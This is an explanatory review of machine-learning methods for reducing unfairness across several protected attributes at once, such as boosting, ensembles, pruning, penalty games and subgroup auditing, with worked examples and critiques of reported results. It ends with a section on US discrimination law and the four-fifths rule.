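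*MMM-fair* (Swati, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that extends the method. Developers can choose among several definitions of fairness, such as equal selection rates or equalized odds, and can use gradient boosting as well as AdaBoost. In gradient boosting, each new tree reduces a combined measure of prediction error and unfairness. The toolkit combines the corrections for all the attributes with a softmax, a smooth alternative to using only the largest correction.

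The toolkit also plots the Pareto front so that developers can compare models before choosing one. A language model explains the results but does not calculate them. The toolkit works only with tabular data and suits small to medium-sized analyses. The paper says that the toolkit reliably finds intersectional biases and reduces disparities without sacrificing accuracy, but gives no figures to support this.

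FairBoost is another extension of AdaBoost for several protected attributes. *FairBoosting Regression*, a software notebook by sulcer, implements a version that predicts numbers instead of classes. It changes how AdaBoost calculates weights and penalises poorly predicted cases, to try to balance performance across groups. Colakovic and Karakatič similarly add a factor for fairness between groups to AdaBoost in *Improved Boosted Classification to Mitigate the Ethnicity and Age Group Unfairness*.

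### Joining existing models with a small network

Boosting has to train every member from scratch. *Muffin* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead combines neural networks that already exist. It uses a public collection of images of eight skin diseases, on which accuracy differed by up to 45 points between lesion sites and 36 points between age groups, but by only about 3 points between men and women.

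For each attribute, they measure unfairness by adding up the distances between the groups' accuracies and the overall accuracy:

Uₐ = Σ | accuracy of group g − overall accuracy |

Reducing unfairness on one attribute often increased it on the other, which Sheng and colleagues compare to a seesaw. For example, an existing correction applied to MobileNet_V3_Small, a small network, reduced unfairness across age groups by 21.05% but increased unfairness across sites by 1.85%. Networks that were already relatively fair on an attribute were also hard to make fairer on it.

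Different networks make different mistakes. Exactly one of two networks was correct on 15.93% of images from disadvantaged site groups. A system that always picked the correct network for these images would be more accurate on the disadvantaged groups than either network was on the advantaged groups.

Muffin tries to learn which network to trust, in four steps:

1. A search algorithm selects members from a pool of trained networks and chooses the design of a small additional network, such as its number of layers.
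2. The additional network learns to turn the members' outputs into a final diagnosis, while the members themselves stay unchanged ("frozen").
3. Muffin calculates a reward from the accuracy and unfairness of the combined system.
4. The search algorithm uses the reward to propose a better combination, and the process repeats 500 times.

The additional network trains only on images from disadvantaged groups, because the members rarely give different predictions for other images. Each image counts once for every disadvantaged group it belongs to, and a group's training weight is the average count of its images. For example, if 30 of a group's 100 images also belong to a second disadvantaged group, the weight is (70 × 1 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.3. Groups that overlap more with other disadvantaged groups therefore have more influence on training.

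The reward is the sum, over the attributes, of accuracy divided by unfairness:

reward = Σₐ accuracy / Uₐ

The table shows four of the resulting systems. Each row gives one network's results before and after Muffin combined it with a partner.

| Network | Partner | Unfairness by age | Unfairness by site | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet_V2 | DenseNet121 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 77.21% → 80.55% |
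| MobileNet_V3_Small | ResNet-34 | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.54 → 0.43 | 76.19% → 81.77% |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet201 | 0.31 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 81.83% → 81.93% |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet121 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 81.28% → 82.10% |

The largest improvement was for MobileNet_V3_Small, whose unfairness fell 26.32% for age and 20.37% for site. Unlike the single-attribute corrections, Muffin reduced unfairness for both attributes in every row.

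But the comparison uses only one of the two members, so some of the improvement may come from adding a better partner. DenseNet121 alone has an accuracy of 81.83% and an unfairness of 0.36 by site, both better than the figures for the system that combines it with ShuffleNet_V2. The combined system improves on DenseNet121 only in unfairness by age, and only slightly (0.29 against 0.31). A fair test would compare each system with its best member.

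The reward also steers the search towards improving attributes that are already closer to fair. For the MobileNet_V3_Small system, lowering unfairness by age from 0.28 to 0.18 would add 1.62 to the reward, while the same reduction by site, from 0.43 to 0.33, would add only 0.58.

Sheng and colleagues intended the additional network to settle disagreements and leave unanimous diagnoses unchanged. In one system, it kept every correct diagnosis that either member made for lesions on the side of the torso. But for oral and genital lesions, it misclassified some images that both members had classified correctly.

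On a second collection of skin images, Muffin reduced unfairness by skin tone and type of disease, but accuracy fell for black skin and rose for white and medium skin. The unfairness score doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only distances from the average. Muffin also measures each attribute separately, so its results do not show how well it worked for, for example, older patients with lesions at a particular site.

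Combining three or four networks made the system much larger but did not increase the reward. Most of the benefit came from adding one well-chosen network to the first, so a developer with limited computing power could get most of it with just two.

### Pruning a large ensemble

Removing some members may also improve an ensemble. Gohar and colleagues narrowed a gap by removing two members by hand. Bian automates this pruning by searching for subsets with both a low error rate and a low discriminative risk, meaning that few decisions change when only the protected attributes change.

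The main algorithm keeps a list of promising subsets:

1. Start the list with a random subset of the desired maximum size.
2. Pick a subset from the list and make a variant by randomly adding or removing a few members.
3. Discard the variant if a subset on the list dominates it, meaning that it is at least as good on error and discriminative risk and better on at least one. Otherwise add the variant, and delete any subsets that are no better than it on either measure.
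4. If the variant joined the list, apply the same test to every subset that differs from it by one member.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds, then choose the subset on the list with the best weighted score.

Bian also proposes a faster algorithm that starts with one member and repeatedly adds the member with the lowest total score when paired with those already chosen. The score for a pair is:

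λ × average error + (1 − λ) × joint risk

The joint risk is the share of people for whom both members' decisions would change. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first member has an error rate of 16%. A candidate with an error rate of 18% and a joint risk of 3% with the first member gets a score of 10%. A second candidate with an error rate of 20% but a joint risk of 1% gets a score of 9.5%. The algorithm chooses the second candidate, although it is less accurate, because it is less likely to discriminate against the same people as the first member.

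Bian tested the main algorithm on ensembles of decision trees. The table compares full and pruned ensembles and gives gaps in selection rates in percentage points. A fifth dataset, with only 118 people, is too small to be informative.

| Dataset | Discriminative risk | Gap by sex | Gap by second attribute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 7.7% → 3.8% | 8.1 → 4.1 | 17.6 → 5.9 (age) | 74.0% → 71.8% |
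| Adult | 6.7% → 6.4% | 19.0 → 17.6 | 9.6 → 9.3 (race) | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Compas | 21.1% → 20.0% | 15.1 → 11.9 | 13.6 → 11.9 (race) | 65.4% → 62.7% |
| Compas, violent offences | 7.0% → 4.1% | 6.8 → 3.4 | 3.6 → 3.6 (race) | 81.7% → 82.6% |

Pruning narrowed seven of the eight gaps between groups and left the other unchanged, although the algorithm's objective did not include minimising them. Only three of the gaps shrank by a statistically significant amount: the gap by age on German Credit, by race on Compas and by sex on the data about violent offences. On this last dataset, F1 fell from 0.30 to 0.24 even though accuracy rose, so the pruned ensemble was probably worse at recognising the rarer outcome.

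Bian's algorithm had the lowest discriminative risk on average when compared with more than ten other pruning methods, which is unsurprising because most of the others aim for accuracy or diversity. FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting, is a more demanding comparison. It ranked better on average for accuracy, discriminative risk and gaps in selection rates, while Bian's algorithm ranked better for gaps in true-positive rates.

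AdaFair had no gaps in selection rates or true-positive rates on the Adult data in these experiments, but its accuracy was only 24.9%. This is the share of people with high incomes, so it must have predicted a high income for everyone. AdaFair reached 84% in Roy and colleagues' tests, so it probably failed to train properly here, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works.

Bian also reports gaps for both attributes together. These would be the most relevant evidence on intersectional groups, but some of the figures look wrong. For one unpruned ensemble on German Credit, the selection-rate gap is about 7 points by sex and 9 by age, but 75 points for the joint attribute. If the joint comparison is between people in both advantaged groups and everyone else, a 75-point gap would require a sex gap of more than 60 points. These figures are therefore not good evidence on whether pruning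 helps or harms intersectional groups.

The main algorithm is also slow, partly because it tests so many neighbouring subsets. The other is much faster, but it did not always balance accuracy and fairness as well.

### Decision trees with different fairness weights

Pruning can only choose from the members it is given, and ordinary training may not produce any that treat the groups more equally. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (Peng, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) presents GroupCART, which trains decision trees to strike different balances between accuracy and fairness.

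A decision tree normally splits the data with the question that reveals most about the outcome. GroupCART also considers how much the question reveals about protected attributes. In simplified form, the score for a question is:

(1 − w) × information about the outcome − w × information about the protected attribute

Suppose one question gives 0.10 bits of information about income and 0.08 about sex, while another gives 0.06 about income and 0.01 about sex. If w is 0.2, the first question scores 0.064 and the second 0.046, so the tree uses the first. If w is 0.5, the scores are 0.010 and 0.025, so the tree uses the second. With several protected attributes, each can have its own weight.

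GroupCART trains up to 20 trees with different weights and compares their accuracy, F1, average odds difference and ratio of selection rates on separate validation data. It discards the inferior trees, and the remaining trees vote on each decision.

With four objectives, few trees beat another on all of them, so an ordinary Pareto front may contain most of the pool. GroupCART therefore uses a stricter comparison that adds up the differences and produces a winner in almost every pair. Taken literally, this would leave at most one unbeaten tree unless there were ties, which is too few for a vote. But the paper reports that several trees usually remain, so it is unclear exactly how the selection works.

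The table shows results for sex and race together, with the size of each gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap by sex | Selection-rate gap by race | True-positive gap by sex | True-positive gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Single tree | 84% | 22 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Adult | MAAT | 85% | 14 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Adult | GroupCART | 83% | 9 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
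| Compas | Single tree | 65% | 11 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Compas | MAAT | 67% | 14 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| Compas | GroupCART | 63% | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |

GroupCART had the smallest gap, or tied for it, in every column, but its accuracy was 2 to 4 points below MAAT's. MAAT's reported F1 on Adult was also much higher (76% against 60%), though the two figures may not be comparable, because the MAAT paper averages F1 over both outcomes.

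Changing the recorded sex or race did not affect any of GroupCART's decisions in these tests, so its discriminative risk was zero. But gaps of up to 12 points remained, which proxies can explain.

Peng and colleagues also tested GroupCART on one attribute at a time, combining nine measures into a single distance from a perfect result. GroupCART had the shortest distance in three of eight tasks and was within two points of the shortest in three more. It had the shortest distance on Bank Marketing even though its selection-rate gap by age was 27 points, compared with 12 for a single ordinary tree, because better results on other measures outweighed the gap.

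### Evolving a population of networks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning*, also create a varied pool of members, but without choosing weights in advance. They start with 100 small neural networks and improve them over 200 generations. In each generation, the algorithm selects promising networks, randomly mixes the parameters of pairs and adds small random changes. It then trains the new networks briefly and keeps the best 100 of the old and new ones.

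One version of the algorithm has three objectives: prediction error, individual unfairness and group unfairness. The fairness objectives use the same benefits as Dentcheva and Tian: 0 for a wrongful rejection, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful selection. Individual unfairness measures how unequal these benefits are among all people, and group unfairness measures how unequal the group averages are. If μ is the average benefit, μ_g is the average in group g, and the formula's adjustable constant is 2, group unfairness is:

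½ Σ P(g) × [ (μ_g / μ)² − 1 ]

This approach can compare intersectional groups, an important advantage over Roy and colleagues' boosting method and Muffin. In tests, the algorithm worked with 16 groups defined by sex and race in data on law students, and 10 in the Adult data.

But the formula gives small groups little weight. If two groups of equal size have average benefits of 0.9 and 1.1, group unfairness is 0.005. If a lender wrongly rejects half of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and makes no other errors, group unfairness is about 0.001. Opposite errors within a group can also cancel out. A group in which 10% of people are wrongly rejected and another 10% wrongly selected has the same average benefit as a group with no errors.

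Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm with different objectives on eight datasets. They scored each version by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs its population covered. The version with all three objectives scored highest on every dataset, although its lead over the version that omitted the group unfairness objective was not significant on German Credit.

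| Objectives | Adult | Compas |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Error and group unfairness | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| Error and individual unfairness | 0.307 | 0.076 |
| All three | 0.317 | 0.136 |

Hypervolume covers all three objectives, so the comparison favours the full version over the others, which each ignore at least one. Adding the group objective to the other two increased hypervolume by 78% on Compas but only 3% on Adult.

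A stronger test is the comparison with Multi-FR, which combines the objectives during ordinary training and produces a single network. Every run of the evolutionary algorithm found at least one network that dominated the result of Multi-FR's basic version. Against versions of Multi-FR that put the objectives on a common scale, the algorithm had a clear advantage on only five of the eight datasets. The exceptions included Adult and the law student data, which had the most groups.

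Another version of the algorithm uses prediction error and eight group measures as objectives. Zhang and colleagues report that it also performs well on eight others it did not use in training. This result is less surprising because they chose the first eight after earlier research found that those measures correlated strongly with the others.

To build an ensemble, the developer can keep every network on the final Pareto front, only the best performers, a diverse subset, or the "knee" networks, for which improving one objective further would make another much worse. Zhang and colleagues report that these ensembles balance the fairness measures better than other ensemble methods. The search trains 100 new networks in each of 200 generations, or about 20,000 in total, each for a short time. This is practical for the networks in these tests, which have a single layer of 64 units, but would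 be much harder for large image classifiers like those in Muffin.

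## Mixing classifiers to satisfy many group constraints

A developer can set a limit on each fairness gap, because improving a fairness score does not guarantee that any particular gap will be small. The aim is then to find the most accurate classifier that stays within all the limits. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* treats this problem as a game in which a learner trains classifiers and an opponent sets penalties for exceeding the limits. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers the learner trained.

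### Turning limits into penalties

Suppose a lender wants the selection rates of men and women to differ by at most c, and the rates of white and non-white people too. Either group could have the higher rate, so each attribute needs two limits, one for each direction. The game gives each limit k a penalty λₖ and combines the error and the penalties in one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − c)

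Here Q is the random mixture, err(Q) is its error rate, and gapₖ(Q) is its gap in the direction that limit k covers. The learner tries to minimize L, and the opponent tries to maximize it. If the mixture exceeds a limit, the opponent can increase L by raising the penalty for that limit. The developer caps the sum of the penalties at a chosen number B.

The aim is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The algorithm approaches one by repeating four steps:

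1. Calculate the penalties from a running total θₖ for each limit, which starts at zero: λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)).
2. Train the classifier that minimises L under these penalties.
3. Add η × (gapₖ − c) to each running total, using the new classifier's gaps. The number η sets the step size.
4. Stop if neither player could improve on the average of its past choices by more than a small amount ν. Otherwise, return to the first step.

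The opponent's best reply to a mixture is to put all of B on the most violated limit. The algorithm uses that reply only to decide when to stop. During training, it adjusts all the penalties gradually.

### Two rounds with sex and race

Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of the four intersectional groups. The classifier can use each applicant's sex, race and a well-calibrated score. In every group, 20 people score 0.55, 20 score 0.45, and the remaining 60 score either 0.8 or 0.2. The people who score 0.8 are 45 white men, 25 white women, 35 non-white men and 15 non-white women. Let B be 2, η be 1 and c be zero.

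In the first round, all the penalties are equal, so the two penalties on each attribute cancel out. The learner trains the most accurate classifier, which selects everyone with a score above 0.5. Men are then 20 points ahead of women, and white people are 10 points ahead of non-white people.

The running totals become 0.2 and −0.2 for the two limits on sex, and 0.1 and −0.1 for the two on race. The net penalty on men's advantage is:

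2 × (e^0.2 − e^−0.2) / (1 + e^0.2 + e^−0.2 + e^0.1 + e^−0.1) ≈ 0.16

The net penalty on white people's advantage is about 0.08. Each sex and each race makes up half of the applicants, so these penalties count double for each person. Selecting a man adds 0.32 to the learner's loss, and selecting a woman subtracts 0.32. Selecting a white applicant adds 0.16, and selecting an applicant of the other race subtracts 0.16.

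A wrong decision has a loss of 1, so the expected loss from selecting someone is 1 − score + charge, and the expected loss from rejecting them is their score. The learner selects a person if their score is above (1 + charge) / 2.

| Group | Charge for selection | Threshold in round 2 | Selected in round 1 | Selected in round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +0.48 | 0.74 | 65 | 45 | 55 |
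| White women | −0.16 | 0.42 | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Non-white men | +0.16 | 0.58 | 55 | 35 | 45 |
| Non-white women | −0.48 | 0.26 | 35 | 55 | 45 |

The second classifier overcorrects, leaving women 20 points ahead of men. An equal mixture of the two classifiers has no gap by sex but still has a 10-point gap by race. In the third round, the net penalty for sex therefore returns to zero, and the net penalty for race doubles to 0.16. The expected error is 30% for the first classifier, 32% for the second and 31% for the mixture.

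Any training method that accepts a weight for each case can carry out the second step. In round 2, wrongly rejecting a qualified non-white woman has a weight of 1.48, compared with 0.52 for a qualified white man. A classifier that does not take sex and race as inputs can still learn from these weights through the other features, so the protected attributes are needed only in the training data.

With smaller steps and more rounds, the mixture approaches the lowest error possible without a gap by sex or race, which is 31% here. That error can be reached by selecting 50% of every group, or by selecting 45% of white men and non-white women and 55% of the other two groups. Both satisfy the limits on sex and race, so a lender who cares about intersectional groups has to add limits for those groups too. Extra limits need not add many rounds, because the maximum number of rounds grows with the logarithm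 of the number of limits. Going from 4 limits to 480 less than quadruples it.

### What the limits guarantee for new applicants

A mixture that stays within its limits on the training data can exceed them on new data. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* proves that, with high probability, each true gap is at most:

c + (1 + 2ν) / B + sampling error

With B = 2, as above, the middle term alone is more than 50 percentage points, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Raising B to 100 reduces this term to about one point but multiplies the maximum number of rounds by 2,500. These are worst-case figures, and the actual gaps can be much smaller.

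For most types of classifier, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as the standard error of a measured rate does. The paper recommends loosening each limit to allow for this error. This keeps the learner from correcting gaps that are due to chance, but it gives the smallest groups the weakest protection.

### Identical applicants, different answers

In the example, both classifiers make the same decision about 320 of the 400 applicants. The other 80 are men with a score of 0.55 and women with a score of 0.45, and each has a 50% chance of a loan. If two of these men have identical records, one may get a loan and the other may not, and the lender can give no reason except chance. A rejected applicant could also keep reapplying until they are approved. The lender can prevent that by storing the result of each person's random draw, but the two men could still get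 different decisions.

One solution is to replace the mixture with a single classifier. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* suggests taking one of the learner's best replies to the final penalties and accepting some loss of accuracy or a modest violation of the limits. But the violation can be large. In the example, each classifier has a 20-point gap by sex, so using either one alone would bring back the problem that the mixture solved.

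The paper also tests a grid of penalties and picks the classifier with the best trade-off. With a single two-valued attribute, this classifier performed almost as well as the mixture on test data. With four groups, however, the grid has three dimensions for selection rates and six for equalized odds, and searching it would take too much computation, according to the paper.

Theory suggests that much less randomness may be enough. In *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) proved that the most accurate classifier within such limits needs to mix only two rules in each intersectional group. This is true even if the limits apply only to overlapping groups, such as women and non-white people.

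Yang, Huang and Chang derived the best possible classifier for yes-or-no decisions with several protected attributes. It is a fixed threshold that shifts from person to person, and it needs chance only for people exactly on the threshold. For limits on selection rates, their formula simplifies to selecting a person with features x if:

P(qualified | x) > t + Σ λ_m × ( P(m | x) / P(m) − 1 )

The threshold without constraints is t, usually 0.5, and the sum covers all intersectional groups m. The weight λ_m is positive for groups whose selection rate has to fall and negative for groups whose rate has to rise. Suppose there are four groups of equal size and only non-white women have a non-zero weight, −0.02. The threshold is then 0.44 for someone who is certainly a non-white woman, 0.48 for someone whose features suggest a 50% chance of it, and 0.52 for someone who certainly is not. If the classifier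 can use protected attributes, the rule becomes one fixed threshold for each group.

When scores are finely graded, this largely answers the objection to random decisions, because few people fall exactly on a threshold. In the loan example, many people share the same score, so more decisions are left to chance.

The formula assumes the developer knows the true probabilities. In practice, a model has to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group and be qualified, which is difficult for rare groups. The developer also has to find the weights. Yang, Huang and Chang searched a grid, but with 21 possible values per weight, even four groups would give 194,481 combinations. They mention optimising the weights as a more accurate alternative, and the penalty game is one way to optimise them.

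In tests on the Adult and Compas data, their classifiers usually achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the reductions approach. The advantage was clearest when the classifiers could not use sex or race to make decisions.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

The penalty game keeps a running total for every limit, which becomes impractical when the number of groups is very large. With 18 two-valued attributes, there are about 387 million groups defined by one or more attributes. Kearns and colleagues replace the opponent with an auditor that looks for one group at a time. The version in their experiments repeats two steps:

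1. The learner trains the classifier that does best against the average of the auditor's past penalties.
2. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap under an equal mixture of all the earlier classifiers. If the gap exceeds the tolerance γ, the auditor puts its whole penalty on that subgroup.

This procedure, called fictitious play, eventually reaches an equilibrium if both players always find their best replies, but nobody has proved that it does so quickly. Kearns and colleagues also give a version with a proven limit on the number of rounds. For 10,000 people, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that limit is almost 15 million rounds.

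Finding the worst-treated subgroup is hard because it is equivalent to a difficult prediction problem. Suppose an auditor tries to predict classifier C's decisions from sex and race alone. C selects half of the applicants, so always guessing "rejected" is right 50% of the time. Guessing "selected" for white men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 55% of the time, which shows that C treats white men differently. In general, a rule that predicts the decisions better than a constant guess points to an unfairly treated subgroup, and such a rule exists when the violation is large enough.

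Finding such rules is hard in the worst case, even if they are simple combinations of attributes, so under standard assumptions no efficient auditor can always succeed. The obstacle is computing time, not the amount of data. The equivalence also explains why ordinary learning methods often work in practice, because a method that predicts the decisions well on a particular dataset can also audit them well.

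In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this with linear regression as a fast substitute for a perfect search. They measured gaps in false-positive rates and compared the game with the reductions approach, which they applied to each attribute separately.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did the game settle? | Did single-attribute limits protect subgroups? |
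|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Yes | Partly |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Yes, within thousands of rounds | Almost as well as the game |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Not after about 180,000 rounds | Partly |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Less clearly | Not consistently |

On Communities and Crime, where the classifier predicts which communities have high rates of violent crime, the game cut the largest size-weighted gap from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a subgroup that makes up 10% of the data, that is a drop from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%. Even when the game did not converge, it produced many classifiers with different trade-offs for a developer to choose from.

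A fast auditor can miss a badly treated subgroup and make the mixture look fairer than it is. To check whether this had happened, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and examined 400 subgroups one by one. At first, mostly white communities had the higher false-positive rate. By round 7, mostly black communities did, and by round 13 the gap had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the largest size-weighted gap had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. The fast auditor therefore worked well here, but two attributes are a much easier test than 18.

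All these results come from the classifiers' training data, so they are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on new cases. The method does have some outside support, since Chen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of five methods for intersectional fairness in which this one was the most effective.

Němeček and colleagues replace the fast auditor with mixed-integer optimisation, which can guarantee finding the worst-treated subgroup in the data. Their training method starts with no fairness limits. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, it searches for the worst-treated subgroup and adds a limit for that subgroup if the gap is too large. The method often needed fewer than 10 such limits. It produces a single interpretable classifier, which also avoids random decisions. The search can still take exponentially long in the worst case.

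Listing the groups can be faster than searching for them, because many combinations of attributes never occur in a small dataset. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo list the groups in GroupFair, which extends the penalty game to overlapping groups. One version retrains a classifier in every round, while the other estimates everyone's probability of being qualified once and then only adjusts the thresholds, as in the loan example. The table shows average training times in seconds when the limits covered every combination in the data.

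| Method | Adult | German Credit | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues | 2,214 | 822 | 1,674 |
| GroupFair, retraining | 817 | 40 | 49 |
| GroupFair, thresholds only | 700 | 13 | 18 |

The three methods achieved similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. GroupFair was about three times as fast on Adult and at least 20 times as fast on the other two datasets. In a separate test with limits on single attributes, the thresholds-only version exceeded its limits on new data more often than the retraining version, perhaps because its probability estimates were imperfect.

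In these comparisons, all the methods weighted gaps by group size, so they barely protected very small groups. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) also used a weighted measure that is less sensitive to small subgroups when it compared false-positive rates for online comments that mention several religions, because some combinations of religions were very rare. Removing the weights would make the limits stricter for small groups, but Yang, Cisse and Koyejo show that the guarantee for new data would then depend on the size of the smallest group.

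### Lowering the worst-off group's error

Limits on gaps can lead to levelling down. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use a similar game to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data. In every round, the learner minimises the weighted sum of the groups' error rates, and the opponent then updates the weights:

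new weight = old weight × exp(η × group's error rate)

Groups with high error rates gain influence relative to the others. The final classifier is an equal mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group error rate within ε of the lowest achievable value. For 24 groups and an ε of one percentage point, that is about 16,000 rounds. The groups can overlap, so a developer can include women, non-white people and non-white women together.

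No group has a higher error rate under the ideal minimax mixture than under a mixture that gives all groups the same rate. If an equal-rate mixture gives every group an error rate of 35%, the worst-off group's rate is also 35%, and the minimax mixture's highest group rate cannot exceed that.

The difference can be large in practice. Diana and colleagues trained both kinds of mixture on Compas, with groups defined by race and by sex and the same type of underlying classifier. With the minimax method, the highest group error rate was about 32.5%, and some groups had rates as low as 29.5%. Equalising the rates raised them to 38–39% for every group. These figures come from the training data.

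Overall error may also be the wrong target where false positives do the most harm, as in predictions of reoffending. But minimising the highest false-positive rate alone is pointless, because a classifier that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero. Diana and colleagues therefore cap each group's false-positive rate and minimise overall error within those limits. On Compas, the most accurate mixture had a false-positive rate of about 37% in the worst-off group. A cap of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a cap of zero gave 44%.

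The theory assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round. This is possible for linear regression, but classifiers usually need approximate training methods, so the guarantee may not hold for them. The guarantee for new data again depends on the size of the smallest group. In two tests, error rates on new data stayed close to those in training, but the groups were large and the data covered bicycle rentals and internet traffic, not decisions about people.

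### Sending groups to a better model

A decision list uses rules to choose a model for each person instead of choosing among several at random, so identical applicants always get the same answer. It starts with an ordinary model. If another model does better for some group, the developer adds a rule that sends that group to the better model, then looks for another improvement. The list applies the newest rule first.

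*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) describes a way for outsiders to propose such rules. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), "bias hunters" identify subgroups for which a model performs worse than it could and submit better models for them. The framework includes ways to verify these submissions.

When groups overlap, a new rule can undo an earlier improvement. The table shows hypothetical error rates, in percent, for four groups of equal size.

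| Step | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 30 | 34 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Send women to a second model | 20 | 20 | 34 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Send non-white people to a third model | 20 | 20 | 14 | 30 | 21 |
| Repair: send women back to the second model | 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 18.5 |

The third model lowers the average error for non-white people from 27% to 22%, but raises it from 20% to 30% for non-white women and from 20% to 25% for women overall. The repair returns women to the earlier model, which has a lower error for them. In other cases, a repair may harm another group and require a further repair.

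This process must end if every change has to lower the overall error by a minimum amount. When a group makes up a share p of all people and a new rule for that group lowers its error by d points, the overall error falls by p × d points, because the rule does not affect anyone else. If the original error is 20% and the developer accepts only changes that lower the overall error by at least 0.5 points, there can be at most 40 changes, including repairs.

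When no further change qualifies, no available model can do much better for any large group on the list. The guarantee is again weak for small groups. A model that cuts the error for 1% of applicants from 60% to 15% lowers the overall error by only 0.45 points, so the developer in this example would reject it. A lower minimum would protect such groups better but require more data to distinguish real improvements from chance. Testing many proposals on the same data also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass.

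The survey reports that the bias bounty framework is guaranteed to converge to the Bayes-optimal model, the most accurate one possible. In practice, this depends on whether people keep finding groups and better models until no improvements remain.

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) proves that a decision list can have an error on every group close to that of the best available model for that group. However, this guarantee improves more slowly with extra data than it would for a model trained for one known group, and it is weaker when the smallest group is rare. A more complex method nearly matches the theoretical rate, and a simple method can match it too if a perfect predictor exists for each group.

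These guarantees apply to each group's error, not to the gaps between groups. In the table, the final error is 14% for non-white men and 20% for everyone else, and the selection rates could differ much more. A lender that needs similar selection rates would still have to set limits on them.

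## What discrimination law requires and restricts

Most methods for narrowing gaps use people's sex or race, at least during training. Discrimination law forbids some of these uses, but it can also hold an organisation responsible for leaving gaps in place. US hiring law is the most developed on both points, and the federal government's approach to it has changed sharply since April 2025.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

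Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such an attribute, for example by deducting points from women's scores. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores without showing that they were relevant to the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

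Computer scientists sometimes use the terms differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* counts a model's reliance on proxies as disparate treatment, even if the groups have equal selection rates. It tests for this with a second model that predicts each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the decision. A US court would usually treat unintentional reliance on proxies as a question of disparate impact.

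The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Classifier A selects 60% of men and 40% of women, so the ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67. The table gives the ratios for A, the half-and-half mixture of A and B, and classifier C.

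| Classifier | Women (against men) | Non-white people (against white people) | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Half A, half B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A fails the rule by sex. The mixture and C pass by sex and by race, and fail only when someone compares intersectional groups.

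The rule is a rough guide, not a legal limit. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not matter if it is based on small numbers. Courts also consider whether chance could explain a difference, and often look for a difference of more than two or three standard errors. A's gap between 200 men and 200 women is four standard errors.

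### Does the law recognise combined groups?

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged a policy of laying off the most recently hired workers first. General Motors had hired almost no Black women before 1964, so the plaintiffs lost their jobs under the policy. A federal court in Missouri rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women earlier, although those women were white. It told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim through another case and refused to let them combine the two claims. An appeals court upheld the result in 1977 on other grounds and said it did not entirely share this reasoning. Crenshaw later made the case a central example of the discrimination people miss when they consider race and sex separately.

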